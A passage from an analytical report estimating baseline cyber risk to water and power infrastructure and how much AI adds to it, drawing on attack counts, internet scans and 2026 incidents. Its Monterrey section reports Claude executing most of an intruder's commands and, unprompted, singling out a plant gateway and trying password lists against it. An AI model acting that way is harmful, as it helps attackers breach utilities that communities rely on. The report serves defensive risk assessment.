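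Ransomware groups carried out most attacks with a known perpetrator, and Ginter and colleagues believe they also carried out most of the rest. It is harder to establish how many attacks began in office systems. In the 2024 breakdown that Peterson cited, 10 of the 76 attacks (13 percent) reached OT directly. No such breakdown exists for 2025, because 65 percent of the public reports don't explain how the attack interrupted operations. For earlier years, Ginter and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of cases to direct compromise of OT, 30 percent to precautionary shutdowns, 30 percent to dependence on disabled IT systems and 10 percent to disruption at suppliers or customers.

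Applying these two shares to the 57 attacks of 2025 gives between 7 and 17 direct attacks on OT. The range is wide, but it is a better starting point than 57 for estimating how AI affects attacks on controllers. The larger number of ransomware cases is the relevant baseline for AI that helps criminals lock office computers.

The fall from 76 to 57 may mean very little. If attacks occurred independently and at a constant rate, two years with this combined total would differ by 19 or more about one time in ten. Real attacks come in clusters because one gang can hit many victims, so chance differences are probably larger. Ginter and colleagues attribute most of the decline to a drop in ransomware that they don't expect to last. Over the same period, attacks by states and hacktivists (hackers with political motives) doubled to 14, though numbers this small can also double by chance. Five of the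 14 were clearly linked to the war in Ukraine.

A count of successful attacks also doesn't measure how much damage each one does. One apparent ransomware attack in 2025 closed the British factories of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month and cost the UK economy an estimated $2.5 billion. Another attack briefly stopped a small Polish hydroelectric plant, and it adds just as much to the count. In most years a few large incidents probably account for most of the money lost, so the count could easily fall while the harm rises, or the reverse.

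### Maschmeyer's trilemma

Sandworm worked for 19 months to cause a six-hour power cut. Maschmeyer explains such disappointing returns by a trade-off between three things that an attacker wants:

- **Speed** is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- **Intensity** combines how severely the attack affects each target with the number of targets.
- **Control** is the attacker's hold over the target system and over the effects.

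The trade-off arises because covert attackers work through systems designed by other people, who can lock them out. If attackers hurry, they have less time to study the system, and they make more mistakes. If they go after more systems, or more sensitive ones, someone is more likely to notice. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. Other things being equal, a gain in one of the three tends to bring some loss in the other two. Maschmeyer argues that spies who infiltrated foreign institutions during the Cold War faced the same problem, and that computers have not removed it.

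Most of the cases show a trade-off between speed, damage and control. Stuxnet's designers achieved precise damage, but it took them five years. In 2016 Sandworm attempted a more destructive attack than in 2015, but it took longer and lost control through an error. In 2017 the same group released NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data, after only six months of preparation. It did measurable damage to Ukraine's economy but also spread to unintended victims.

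The power cut of October 2022 is a harder test of Maschmeyer's trilemma. Maschmeyer accepts that an operation that improved on speed, intensity and control together would count against the theory. Compared with 2016, Sandworm was faster in 2022 and made no known error that spoiled the attack, and the outage may have lasted longer. Proska and colleagues observe that the attackers did fewer kinds of damage than in 2015 and 2016, which suggests they gave up some intensity for speed. But without the number of customers affected, nobody can say whether the attack was less intense for the public. The trilemma is also a claim about operations under the same conditions, and by 2022 Sandworm had had seven years to practise since its first power cut.

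The attacks in Poland fit the theory loosely. The attackers reached more than 30 sites on one day but did not interrupt generation at the farms. At the smaller heat plant, they failed to connect to some of the equipment, probably because they had not studied it thoroughly. Yet they stopped a turbine there 11 days after the first recorded search of the mobile network, much faster than any attack in Maschmeyer's study. Weak protection seems to have saved them time that Sandworm needed in 2015. Attacks on exposed water controllers need even less preparation, and attackers who don't care which town loses water pressure have little need for secrecy.

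Healey considers the trilemma an important insight but objects that Maschmeyer looks at operations in isolation, when one operation can give access to thousands of organisations and many small ones can add up. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that attackers who scale up their operations lose control, which makes the results less useful to them. Both may be right, because Maschmeyer is asking whether cyberattacks help a state reach its goals, while an estimate of risk is concerned with how much harm they do. NotPetya's unintended victims made it a less precise tool for Russia, but their losses still belong in the baseline. The trilemma is therefore a better guide to how often states will choose such attacks than to how much damage a reckless one could do.

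### Errors in the record

Some recorded incidents did not happen as first described. In February 2021 a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the lye setting at Oldsmar's water plant and that an operator had reversed it. The story became a standard example of the danger to water supplies. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. There are so few serious cases at small water plants that including Oldsmar would noticeably raise the baseline.

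An attack can also be mistaken for a fault, as one in Poland initially was. Contractors were doing maintenance at the smaller heat plant when its turbine stopped, so the company blamed the contractors' engineers and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the others that day, and then needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. Without those other attacks, the stoppage would probably have been recorded as human error. Restoring the controllers had also erased their logs, as sensible repairs often do, so other plants may well have had attacks that they still regard as faults.

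Secrecy and delay distort the figures as well. Tomlinson points out in *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again* that the public learned of Ukraine's 2022 power cut only 13 months later, from Mandiant's account. Ginter and colleagues classed the attack on Poland as a near miss and left it out of their 2025 total because power and heat kept flowing. By their criteria, the turbine stoppage disclosed in August 2026 should raise the total from 57 to at least 58. They say their numbers are certain to be too low because some victims can't disclose attacks, governments censor news from war zones, and the researchers can't read reports in every language.

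Counts of past attacks also depend on how "destructive" is defined. Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, said in an interview carried by SecurityWeek that he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. Ginter and colleagues list the stoppage at the Polish hydroelectric plant in the same year. Both statements can be true if "destructive" excludes attacks that only interrupt production, but an analyst who relied on Dudek's would count no earlier cases.

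Much of this evidence comes from security companies, which profit when people worry about attacks. Waterfall, for example, recommends the kind of hardware it sells. Its cases are therefore worth checking, and readers can do so because the company publishes the full list. Its commercial interest gives little reason to distrust the fall in attacks it reports, because reporting a fall can't have helped sales.

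### Restraint or inability

Even a complete record of past attacks would not show whether serious attacks are rare because attackers can't carry them out or because they choose not to. Forrester's Harrington told TechTarget that organised criminals have little interest in hurting people, because it is bad for business, and that states fear retaliation in kind. Ginter and colleagues add that a state will use the cheapest method that achieves its aim, since defenders soon learn to block an expensive one. They infer that states can do considerably more than they have shown. That is plausible, but a period without serious attacks, however long, would not be evidence against it.

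Healey similarly argues that states have mostly acted with restraint, but that a government that fears for its survival may take greater risks. Maschmeyer answers that the trilemma applies whatever the attackers intend, so even a state that gave up all restraint would find it exceedingly difficult to do war-like damage to a chosen target in a useful way.

Restraint can't explain the cases where attackers plainly tried to do damage and failed, such as Sandworm's error in 2016 and the blocked program at Poland's larger heat plant. These cases suggest that even state groups have real limits on their ability. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the attackers might have been able to interrupt generation but didn't. They may have held back, or they may not have known how. The security company Dragos reports that several groups now study how to disrupt physical processes once they are inside, and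 TechTarget quotes its view that these teams "are being told to prepare to act". If Dragos is right, past restraint is a poor guide to the next few years.

No cyberattack is known to have blacked out a whole country between 2015 and 2025, but that record is weak evidence that such attacks are very rare. If they occurred at random at a rate of λ per year, the chance of 11 years without one would be e^(−11λ). That chance is about 33 percent if attacks average one per decade and about 90 percent if they average one per century, so the record is consistent with both rates. It is strong evidence only against rates above about one every four years, for which the chance of 11 years without an attack would be 5 percent or less. Even that limit might no longer hold if attackers' motives changed.

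In the formula, restraint limits the number of attackers N and their attempts f, while inability limits the chance of success p. How much AI could add to the baseline by improving attackers' skills therefore depends on which of the two has kept successful attacks rare. Suppose that one attack a year stops a power plant. If attackers made two attempts that year, p is 0.5 and better skills could at most double the number of successes. If they made 100, p is 0.01 and better skills could increase successes up to a hundredfold. In the first case, a war that led to 20 attempts would do far more harm than any improvement in skill. The public record isn't yet enough to tell the two cases apart, because it lists successes much more completely than attempts.

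## Counting the weaknesses that can be exploited without AI

Counting vulnerable plants is another way to judge how easily attackers could succeed. If thousands of controllers already accept connections from anyone on the internet, attackers need little skill to reach them, and AI can add little to that step. The available figures come from internet scans, utility inspections and lists of published flaws, and each measures something different.

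### What scans find

Scanning companies regularly contact public internet addresses and record any replies. Many controllers reply with their maker and model, so researchers can count them from these records without connecting to a plant's equipment themselves.

On 3 August 2026, the security company Forescout (2026) counted 4,407 exposed controllers made by Rockwell Automation, the US manufacturer whose equipment attackers had targeted at water utilities the week before. Of these, 2,844 were in the United States, over 70 percent of them on mobile phone networks. Four days earlier, the scanning company Censys had found 4,148 worldwide, 2,945 of them in the United States (*CISA Alert*, 2026). It also found 4,117 exposed controllers of one Siemens model, but 86 percent of those were in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria.

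These totals count internet addresses, which is not the same as counting plants. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, examined what the addresses belonged to. Cheek, a researcher at the security company Flare, found that a single site often uses several neighbouring addresses. A sample of 434 US addresses formed only 285 groups, a ratio of 1.52. Dividing the Censys total for the United States by that ratio gives:

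2,945 / 1.52 ≈ 1,900 sites

Cheek has only moderate confidence that the true number is between 1,600 and 2,100, because the sample was not random and neighbouring addresses sometimes belong to unrelated customers.

At least a third of the addresses belonged to cellular modems with a controller behind them. The modem passes outside traffic to the controller, so the controller is exposed, but a utility that secures only the controller may leave the modem open. Some of the "controllers" were decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek removed 57 of these from Flare's data, whereas Censys labels decoys but leaves them in its total.

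Many devices are also online only part of the time. Flare found 1,512 US devices at one moment and 2,810 over a month. Hardly any of the devices it could identify had changed address, so most of the extra devices in the monthly count were not repeats. An operator who checks once and finds nothing may have checked while the device was offline.

| Count | What it includes | US total |
|---|---|---|
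| Censys, 30 July | Addresses, including modems and decoys | 2,945 |
| Forescout, 3 August | Addresses | 2,844 |
| Cheek, at one moment | Addresses, without known decoys | 1,512 |
| Cheek, over a month | Addresses, including devices that come and go | 2,810 |
| Cheek's estimate | Separate sites at one moment | 1,600–2,100 |

Much of the gap between Censys's count and Flare's lower one probably comes from how each company worded its search. Cheek suggests that the gap arose because the two used different scanning services, but Forescout used the same service as Flare and found nearly as many devices as Censys. WaterISAC, the US water industry's centre for sharing threat information, makes the gap look even larger in *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) by giving Censys's worldwide figure of 4,148 as a count of US devices. But it sensibly concludes that a utility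 has to check its own connections, because no outside count can show whether that utility is exposed.

Exposure has fallen over the years. Forescout's count dropped 47 percent, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. Those were the highest and lowest counts, and the number had risen about 6 percent by August, but a fall this large over six years is unlikely to be noise. Shorter trends are less reliable. The Censys count for the United States fell 24 percent between April and July 2026, but Cheek could not tell whether utilities had disconnected devices or the devices were just offline that day.

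A scan can't show whether an exposed controller has a good password or what it does, which could be anything from running a town's only well pump to reporting a tank level. Scans also miss equipment on mobile operators' private networks, and would probably have missed the private network that attackers used to reach a Polish heat plant in 2025.

### How many water systems are exposed

If each of the 1,900 exposed Rockwell sites belonged to a different one of the 152,000 US public water systems, about 1 system in 80 would be exposed at any moment. Including the devices that come and go, the figure would be nearer 1 in 40.

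The true share for Rockwell equipment must be lower than that, because factories, power companies and building owners use the same controllers. Including other makers' equipment would raise the share. Siemens equipment would probably add little, since at most about 580 of the exposed Siemens controllers Censys found were outside the four European countries. On these figures, a small minority of US water systems seem to be directly exposed to the internet.

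The low share offers little reassurance, because attackers don't have to pick a target before looking for a way in. Those who don't care which town they disrupt can start from the exposed devices, and 1,900 sites give them plenty of targets. The share also doesn't measure how many people are at risk, because the 152,000 systems range from those serving big cities to those serving campsites with their own well.

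### Inspections and published flaws

Inspectors can find weaknesses that scans can't, such as shared passwords or a missing barrier between office and plant networks. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 had broken basic planning rules, for instance by omitting parts of a required risk assessment. Inspectors also found unchanged default passwords, and accounts that former employees could still use.

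The 70 percent figure measures compliance with planning rules, and a utility's paperwork doesn't establish whether its controllers are exposed. The rules also apply only to systems serving more than 3,300 people, so the inspections leave out most small towns. In November 2024 the EPA's inspector general published the results of an outside scan of 1,062 large drinking water systems. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them, or 9 percent, which together served about 26.6 million people. Neither percentage measures the share of all US water systems that an attacker could disrupt.

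Risk is even harder to estimate from lists of published software flaws. A flaw matters only if a plant runs the affected version with the relevant feature switched on, and an attacker can reach it. Forescout found 22 exposed Rockwell devices in cities that the July attackers had targeted, and 19 of them ran software with a flaw published in 2017. Forescout could not confirm that the relevant feature was switched on, or that these were the devices the attackers reached.

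The attackers may not have needed a software flaw, since Forescout points out that they could have caused all the publicly described effects without one. Rockwell Automation (2026) did not link the attacks to any particular flaw in its notice to customers, and explained that the attackers had set passwords on controllers that had none. A controller with no password and a direct connection to a modem is working as designed, so it would not appear on a list of software flaws. A utility could therefore install every available patch and still be as easy to attack.

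### Warnings from 2018 to July 2026

Rockwell told customers to keep controllers off the public internet as early as 2018, according to CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems*. It repeated the advice in 2024 and again in March 2026.

In late 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers showed what could happen to utilities that ignored such advice. The group, which the US government regards as a front for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into controllers in the United States, Britain, Israel and Ireland. The controllers were made by the Israeli company Unitronics, and many still had default passwords. The US government counted at least 75 compromised devices in several sectors, according to the Irish Times. At a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, the attackers put anti-Israel messages on the equipment's screens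 but caused no major disruption. In February 2024 CISA and its partners listed the most important steps for water utilities, the first of which was to reduce exposure to the internet.

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, the EPA's *U.S. water systems should strengthen cybersecurity in light of Middle East activity* (2026) again advised utilities to limit exposure and replace default passwords. On 7 April, the EPA, the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency jointly warned that attackers linked to Iran were already disrupting US control equipment. The same day, the EPA (2026) announced that organisations in several sectors had reported wiped settings, sensor tampering and disrupted operator screens, which led to stoppages and financial losses.

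The agencies updated this advisory on 22 July. According to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), they added that the attackers had begun to target Siemens and Schneider Electric devices as well as Rockwell's, and to copy the files that hold a plant's control programs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agencies also found the attackers had altered some programs so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without alerting the operators. Water plants in Minnesota began to fail four days after the update.

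### The attacks of July 2026

On Monday 27 July, a water operator in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the treatment plant wasn't working. The city asked people to save water and drew on a storage tank while the crew spent a couple of hours taking manual control of the pump (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). The state then told city officials that other towns had the same problem.

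In nearby Plymouth, the attack affected two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, all of which used cellular connections. The city of Maple Plain briefly declared a state of emergency. On 28 July Minnesota's IT agency reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 water systems in the state. Two days later CISA (2026) urged water utilities across the country to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible.

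The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked operators out and cut the devices off from the screens that monitored them. CISA warned that this had already led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. At least one organisation told the FBI that someone had altered its control programs at several sites.

The published totals grew over the following weeks, partly because each source counted something different:

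| Date | Source | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Minnesota's IT agency | More than 30 water systems in the state |
| 30 July | FBI and EPA | Utilities in at least 7 states |
| By 4 August | Unnamed sources in news reports | At least 12 states |
| 18 August | Musheno | 55 attacks in 9 states |
| 21 August | CISA | More than 100 exposed systems |

The figure of 12 states comes from unnamed sources, cited for example in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*. Forescout and CyberScoop both credit it to the FBI and EPA, but the agencies' notice gives only seven. The count of 55 attacks comes from Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (2026), which relies on press reports and expert analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) breaks the attacks down by state, with 36 in Minnesota, 9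 in Michigan, 3 in Georgia and the other 7 in six other states.

CISA's total is the most authoritative but is easy to misunderstand. CISA, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026), said attackers targeted "over 100 internet-exposed systems" in July, commonly through controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. Headlines such as SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* replaced "systems" with "utilities". But one utility can own many such systems (Plymouth had 16 affected sites), and "targeted" doesn't necessarily mean the attack succeeded. The total could also be too low for the whole campaign, because Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin of victims outside the water sector.

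Even if all 100 did belong to different utilities, they would make up only about 1 in 1,500 of the country's public water systems. They are a much larger part of the exposed equipment. Treating each system as one site gives:

100 / 1,900 ≈ 5 percent

So attackers who used the same weakness against every exposed Rockwell site in the country could have reached roughly 20 times as many sites as they did in July, or closer to 40 times as many counting sites that are online only part of the time. Many of these sites have nothing to do with water, so the multiple for water systems is smaller. The number of exposed sites sets a rough limit on how far anyone, with or without AI, could scale up this kind of attack unless utilities connect more equipment.

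### How much harm the attacks did

Most of the July attacks caused a loss of view or control, which is Level 2 on the scale of harm. The worst known case was in Clayton County, Georgia, where attackers locked operators out and shut down a pumping station at night. Water pressure fell, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, so officials briefly told residents to boil their water. Musheno rated this attack medium in severity and the other 54 low or medium-low. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, likewise said in PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states* that very few cases had been disruptive.

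Measured in person-days without water, the harm in Braham was close to zero. Even if all 1,700 people had been without water for the two hours, the loss would have been about 140 person-days (1,700 × 2 / 24), and the storage tank presumably prevented most of that. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that quick manual control and backup water prevented severe effects such as flooding. This overstates their success, since utilities had already reported flooding to the FBI, but no published account describes deaths, poisoned water or a long loss of supply.

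The extra work lasted longer than the outages. A week after the attack, Braham's plant was still disconnected from the internet and its staff had to be inside the building to change anything, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). The city's public works department has two people. Regaining control of a locked controller can require erasing its program, so a utility without a backup copy may have to pay someone to write the program again. A measure based only on lost water would leave out this added work and expense.

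Several later accounts make the July attacks look more sophisticated than the evidence supports. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, writes that the attackers in some cases disabled alarms and shutdown processes. That detail appears to come from the 22 July advisory update, which described an earlier campaign and came out before the attacks in Minnesota. The FBI's report of altered programs means similar tampering was possible in the late July attacks too, but their known effects were mainly lockouts and lost connections.

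Sai Molige of Forescout told CyberScoop that the speed and scale of the attacks pointed to mass scanning for exposed devices rather than new flaws, custom software or months of preparation. The FBI and EPA, CISA, and Rockwell issued notices on 30 July, none of which mentions AI. The attacks are therefore good evidence of how much disruption simple methods can cause, whether or not the attackers had help from AI.

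### Who was behind them

US officials suspected Iran but had not formally blamed it as of 27 August 2026, according to Paganini. Within days, investigators had formed a preliminary view that Iranian hackers were probably responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026). An unnamed expert also told McLaughlin of intelligence linking the attacks to the Revolutionary Guard.

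The public evidence is mostly circumstantial. The timing fits the war, and the targets and methods resemble those of CyberAv3ngers. But Forescout found no confirmed link between the July attacks and the campaign in the April advisory, and almost anyone could copy methods this simple. Accounts differ on whether the group claimed responsibility. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that it had not, but the CSIS commentary describes a statement in which it did. Such a claim would prove little, because Iranian groups often exaggerate their attacks.

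Small Wars Journal suspects that the attackers concentrated on Minnesota for political reasons, since the state is prominent in this year's elections. Another possibility is that they didn't choose Minnesota but searched for one contractor's set-up, which happened to be common there. The FBI and EPA noted that several victims had similar set-ups from contractors, and 19 of the 22 exposed devices that Forescout found in the targeted cities were on the same mobile network. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

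Who the attackers were matters to the baseline mainly because it affects how often they will try again. Attempts may become less frequent when the war ends if Iran was responsible, but may not if the attackers were opportunists who happened on an easy target. In either case, the chance that an attempt succeeds depends on the same exposed controllers.

### A British generator

A small British power plant also shut down in July 2026, reportedly for four days after an attack by hackers linked to Iran. The Sunday Telegraph broke the story in late August. The British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" and said there had never been a risk to the wider energy system. In its statement, as quoted by The Irish Times, the government did not confirm how long the shutdown lasted or any link to Iran, and did not call the incident a cyberattack.

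Other newspapers repeated the story, but almost everything known comes from the Telegraph's report, according to SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre, which handles attacks on important British infrastructure, had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power stations. This would be expected if the generator was too small to be regulated, but it also leaves the story without independent support.

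An analyst could reasonably count this case in the baseline as a probable attack that stopped one plant, with no customers known to have lost power. Nothing published shows whether the attackers stopped the generator or the owner shut it down as a precaution. The plant was down for four days, while most of the Ukrainian power cuts lasted hours, but the difference may be due more to a small operator's difficulty in repairing its systems than to the attackers' skill. Phil Tonkin of Dragos argues that such attacks are often easy to repeat at many sites. This case can't show whether that is true in Britain, because the weakness is not public.

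### Why known weaknesses persist

Many utilities that are still exposed after eight years of warnings may not know it, so they aren't necessarily negligent. CISA warned in July that operators, suppliers and contractors had installed cellular modems that utilities never documented and that routine security scans may miss, even at organisations with mature security. A contractor might add a modem to avoid a long drive whenever a pump needs adjusting, and the utility may never enter it in its equipment list. If the contractor later loses the job, the utility may have nobody left who knows about the modem.

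Forescout found signs of similar neglect elsewhere in the affected cities' systems, including expired security certificates and a server that had shown only a default web page since April 2019. These may be harmless, but they suggest that nobody was keeping track of what the cities had connected to the internet.

A breach at a supplier can also expose all its customers, however well they secure their own networks. In August a ransomware group leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control systems to water utilities. According to a security executive quoted by SC Media, the files include system designs and individual customers' settings.

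Cost only partly explains why these weaknesses remain. The EPA said in April that water systems often need to change their procedures rather than buy expensive equipment, and setting a password costs almost nothing. But taking a controller offline removes the remote access that lets two people run a town's water. Braham's mayor, Nate George, said that another employee or new security technology would strain a budget that depends on state aid, which has stayed flat while costs have risen. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association chose not to add remote access because keeping it secure would take too much time, money and expertise.

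Responsibility is divided as well. The manufacturer warns its customers but can't see how they connect its products. The contractor installs the modem, a phone company carries the traffic, and the utility owns the equipment but may have no one who understands it. Tens of thousands of local departments run US water systems, and most have water engineers on staff but few security specialists. Each party can reasonably believe that somebody else has checked the connection. Until July 2026, a town that left its controller online would usually have seen no harm from it, so it was easy to put off acting on the warnings.

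## Judging incidents in which attackers used AI

Most of the public evidence that AI has helped attackers against infrastructure comes from a handful of incidents in 2026. News reports tend to call all of them AI attacks. In some, AI did most of the technical work, while in others nobody has shown that the attackers used it. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. What shows that the attackers used AI?
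2. What did the AI do?
3. Would the attackers probably have achieved the same result without it?
4. How far did the attack get on the scale of harm?

The best evidence of AI use is a record of the attackers' exchanges with a model, either from their own computers or from the company that runs the model. Oddities in a program's code are weaker evidence, since people write odd code too. A claim that attackers used AI is hard to check when whoever makes it, even a government, doesn't publish their reasons.

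AI can affect the chance of success, the number of attempts or the number of attackers in the risk formula, depending on what it did in the incident.

The third question is the hardest, because nobody can rerun the attack without AI. An analyst can still ask whether other attackers have done the same without AI, and whether these attackers had the skill to do so. Attackers can also use AI without gaining anything. In the December 2025 attack in Poland, for example, a function that AI probably wrote ran more slowly than a simpler method would have.

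The table gives short answers for five cases. No published evidence shows that AI caused a physical effect in any of them.

| Case | Evidence of AI use | What AI did | Same result likely without AI? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, January 2026 | Attacker's own files | Planned, wrote tools, noticed a route towards the plant | Office break-in: yes, with more skill or time. Attempt on the plant: perhaps not | Level 1 |
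| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Official statement without published proof | Wrote scripts | Unknown | No disruption reported |
| US water utilities, July 2026 | None published | Nothing known | Yes | Mostly Level 2, some Level 3 |
| Taiwanese government and energy companies, July 2026 | Attackers' own files, official confirmation | Ran much of the intrusion | Probably, with more labour | Level 1 at the government, none known at the energy companies |
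| ZionSiphon, a program aimed at Israeli water plants | Invented names in the code | Probably wrote parts of it | Yes, since it did nothing | None |

### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of two commercial AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The security company Gambit uncovered the campaign, recovered many of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in OT, to help with the utility's case. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

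The evidence that the attackers used AI is therefore about as strong as such evidence gets. Trend Micro, another security company, also matched the campaign to a group whose leaked conversations with an AI agent describe break-ins at six Mexican government entities in just over a week.

Gambit found that Claude executed about 75 percent of the remote commands sent to government computers in the wider campaign, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*. SC Media attributes the campaign to a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group. Either way, very few people broke into nine agencies in about two and a half months and, by Gambit's count, took 195 million identity and tax records. The 75 percent figure measures how much of the work the attacker delegated,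 but it doesn't show how much of it the attacker could have done alone.

At the water utility, Claude planned the intrusion and wrote the tools, including a 17,000-line program that it kept revising as parts failed. GPT sorted the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish. All the techniques were publicly known. Dragos judges that AI cut the time needed to build these tools from days or weeks to hours.

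That judgement is an expert's estimate, since nobody timed the same attacker without AI. It also covers only one part of an attack. Sandworm prepared for 19 months before it cut off power in Ukraine in 2015. If AI had saved the group three weeks of tool-building, the preparation would have been about 4 percent shorter. To make a large difference, AI would have had to shorten the 14 months that Sandworm spent learning to operate the control systems. The Monterrey files contain no evidence on whether AI could do this, because the intruder never reached any controls.

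The attacker had asked Claude to survey a water utility's office network and had not mentioned industrial equipment. Claude identified a server that passes data between the plant and the office as a gateway to industrial systems and recommended it as a priority target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that every attempt failed and that the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached a control system or even seen how the plant was running.

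On the scale of harm, the incident therefore stayed at Level 1. An experienced intruder could have done as much to the office network without AI, though perhaps not as quickly. AI may have contributed more to the attempt on the plant, because this attacker showed no knowledge of OT and might not have recognized the gateway without it.

Dragos concludes that current AI models give attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but make OT "more visible" to intruders who are already inside an office network. The files support the first conclusion for this attacker and the models of January 2026. They can't show what a better attacker could do with the stronger models released since. The second conclusion rests on one model identifying one gateway, though the discovery doesn't seem to have depended on luck.

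Making plants more visible to intruders could matter a good deal, because far more criminals break into office networks than try to reach a plant. Suppose, using invented figures, that intruders get into 1,000 utilities' office networks in a year and 1 percent of them go on to try the plant. If AI drew enough intruders' attention to the plant to raise that share to 5 percent, attempts would rise from 10 to 50, even though each would be no more likely to succeed.

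WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* infers that AI expands the pool of attackers capable of targeting OT. The Monterrey case is evidence that more attackers may try, but not that they would succeed, because a hard-to-guess password stopped this one.

Dragos sells OT security, and some of its claims reflect that interest. An advertisement for its full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, describes an AI that "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems", but the company's own findings describe a failed login at a gateway. Dragos also argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need to monitor their plant networks, and it sells a product for doing so. The advice may be sound, but prevention worked in Monterrey. The finding that AI added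 no new industrial capability is more credible because Dragos would profit from the opposite conclusion.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs in the United States. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), contains both observations and inferences, which press reports have tended not to distinguish.

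The agencies observed attackers looking for poorly protected controllers and building and testing tools to use on them. The attackers wrote scripts with the help of AI, disguised them as ordinary monitoring software, and used them to read and write data on controllers. Changing data on a working controller could affect the process it runs, but the agencies describe such effects only as possibilities. They name no victim and report no stoppage or damage.

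The agencies infer that the attackers are probably preparing to disrupt infrastructure, and that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against industrial systems. They publish no measurements to support the claim about AI, such as how long the scripts took to write or how skilled the attackers were. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. Intelligence agencies often have good reasons to keep such details secret, but without them readers can't tell whether "dramatically" means twice as fast or a hundred times as fast.

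How much expertise AI replaced depends on who the attackers were. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the agencies did not attribute the activity, and that the White House and the NSA did not respond to questions. If the attackers were the Iran-linked hackers named in the agencies' July warning, they had probably studied industrial controllers for years, and AI mainly saved them time. If they were newcomers, AI may have made the attacks possible.

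Even newcomers would have had existing material to work with. The attackers relied on known flaws, weak passwords and public information about the controllers, and they built their scripts on free software that engineers use for legitimate work. A competent programmer could have combined these without AI. The advisory is good evidence that attackers now use AI for this kind of work, but it doesn't show how much AI helps them.

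There may also be few easy targets. In July, Censys found at most about 580 exposed controllers of one Siemens model outside four European countries. The number of vulnerable devices is probably higher, because the advisory covers five families of controllers, including some inside networks with poor internal barriers.

Brian Proctor, who heads Frenos, a company that tests industrial systems for weaknesses, told Greig that the reported activity is the first half of an operation and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. He is probably right about crude disruption, since anyone who can change a controller's settings can usually stop whatever it runs. Precise damage is harder, because the attacker has to know what each value controls in that plant. Reading data from the controllers could supply some of that knowledge, which is a good reason to take the reconnaissance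 seriously.

### Whether AI played a part in the July water attacks

Press accounts differ on AI's role in the July attacks on US water utilities. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) presents the attacks and the shutdown of a small British power plant as part of a wave that AI is making easier. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026), an article in a Chinese trade publication, says there is no evidence that AI played a part in the water attacks.

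Sabin's article contains less disagreement than its headline suggests. Its main link between AI and the water attacks is the Siemens advisory, which came out three weeks after the attacks in Minnesota. Those attacks are known to have affected Rockwell controllers, and the advisory doesn't mention them. The experts Sabin interviewed say AI generally helps attackers by saving time and expertise, but Sabin quotes none of them as saying it helped in Minnesota. They agree that AI hasn't fundamentally changed how hackers break into these systems.

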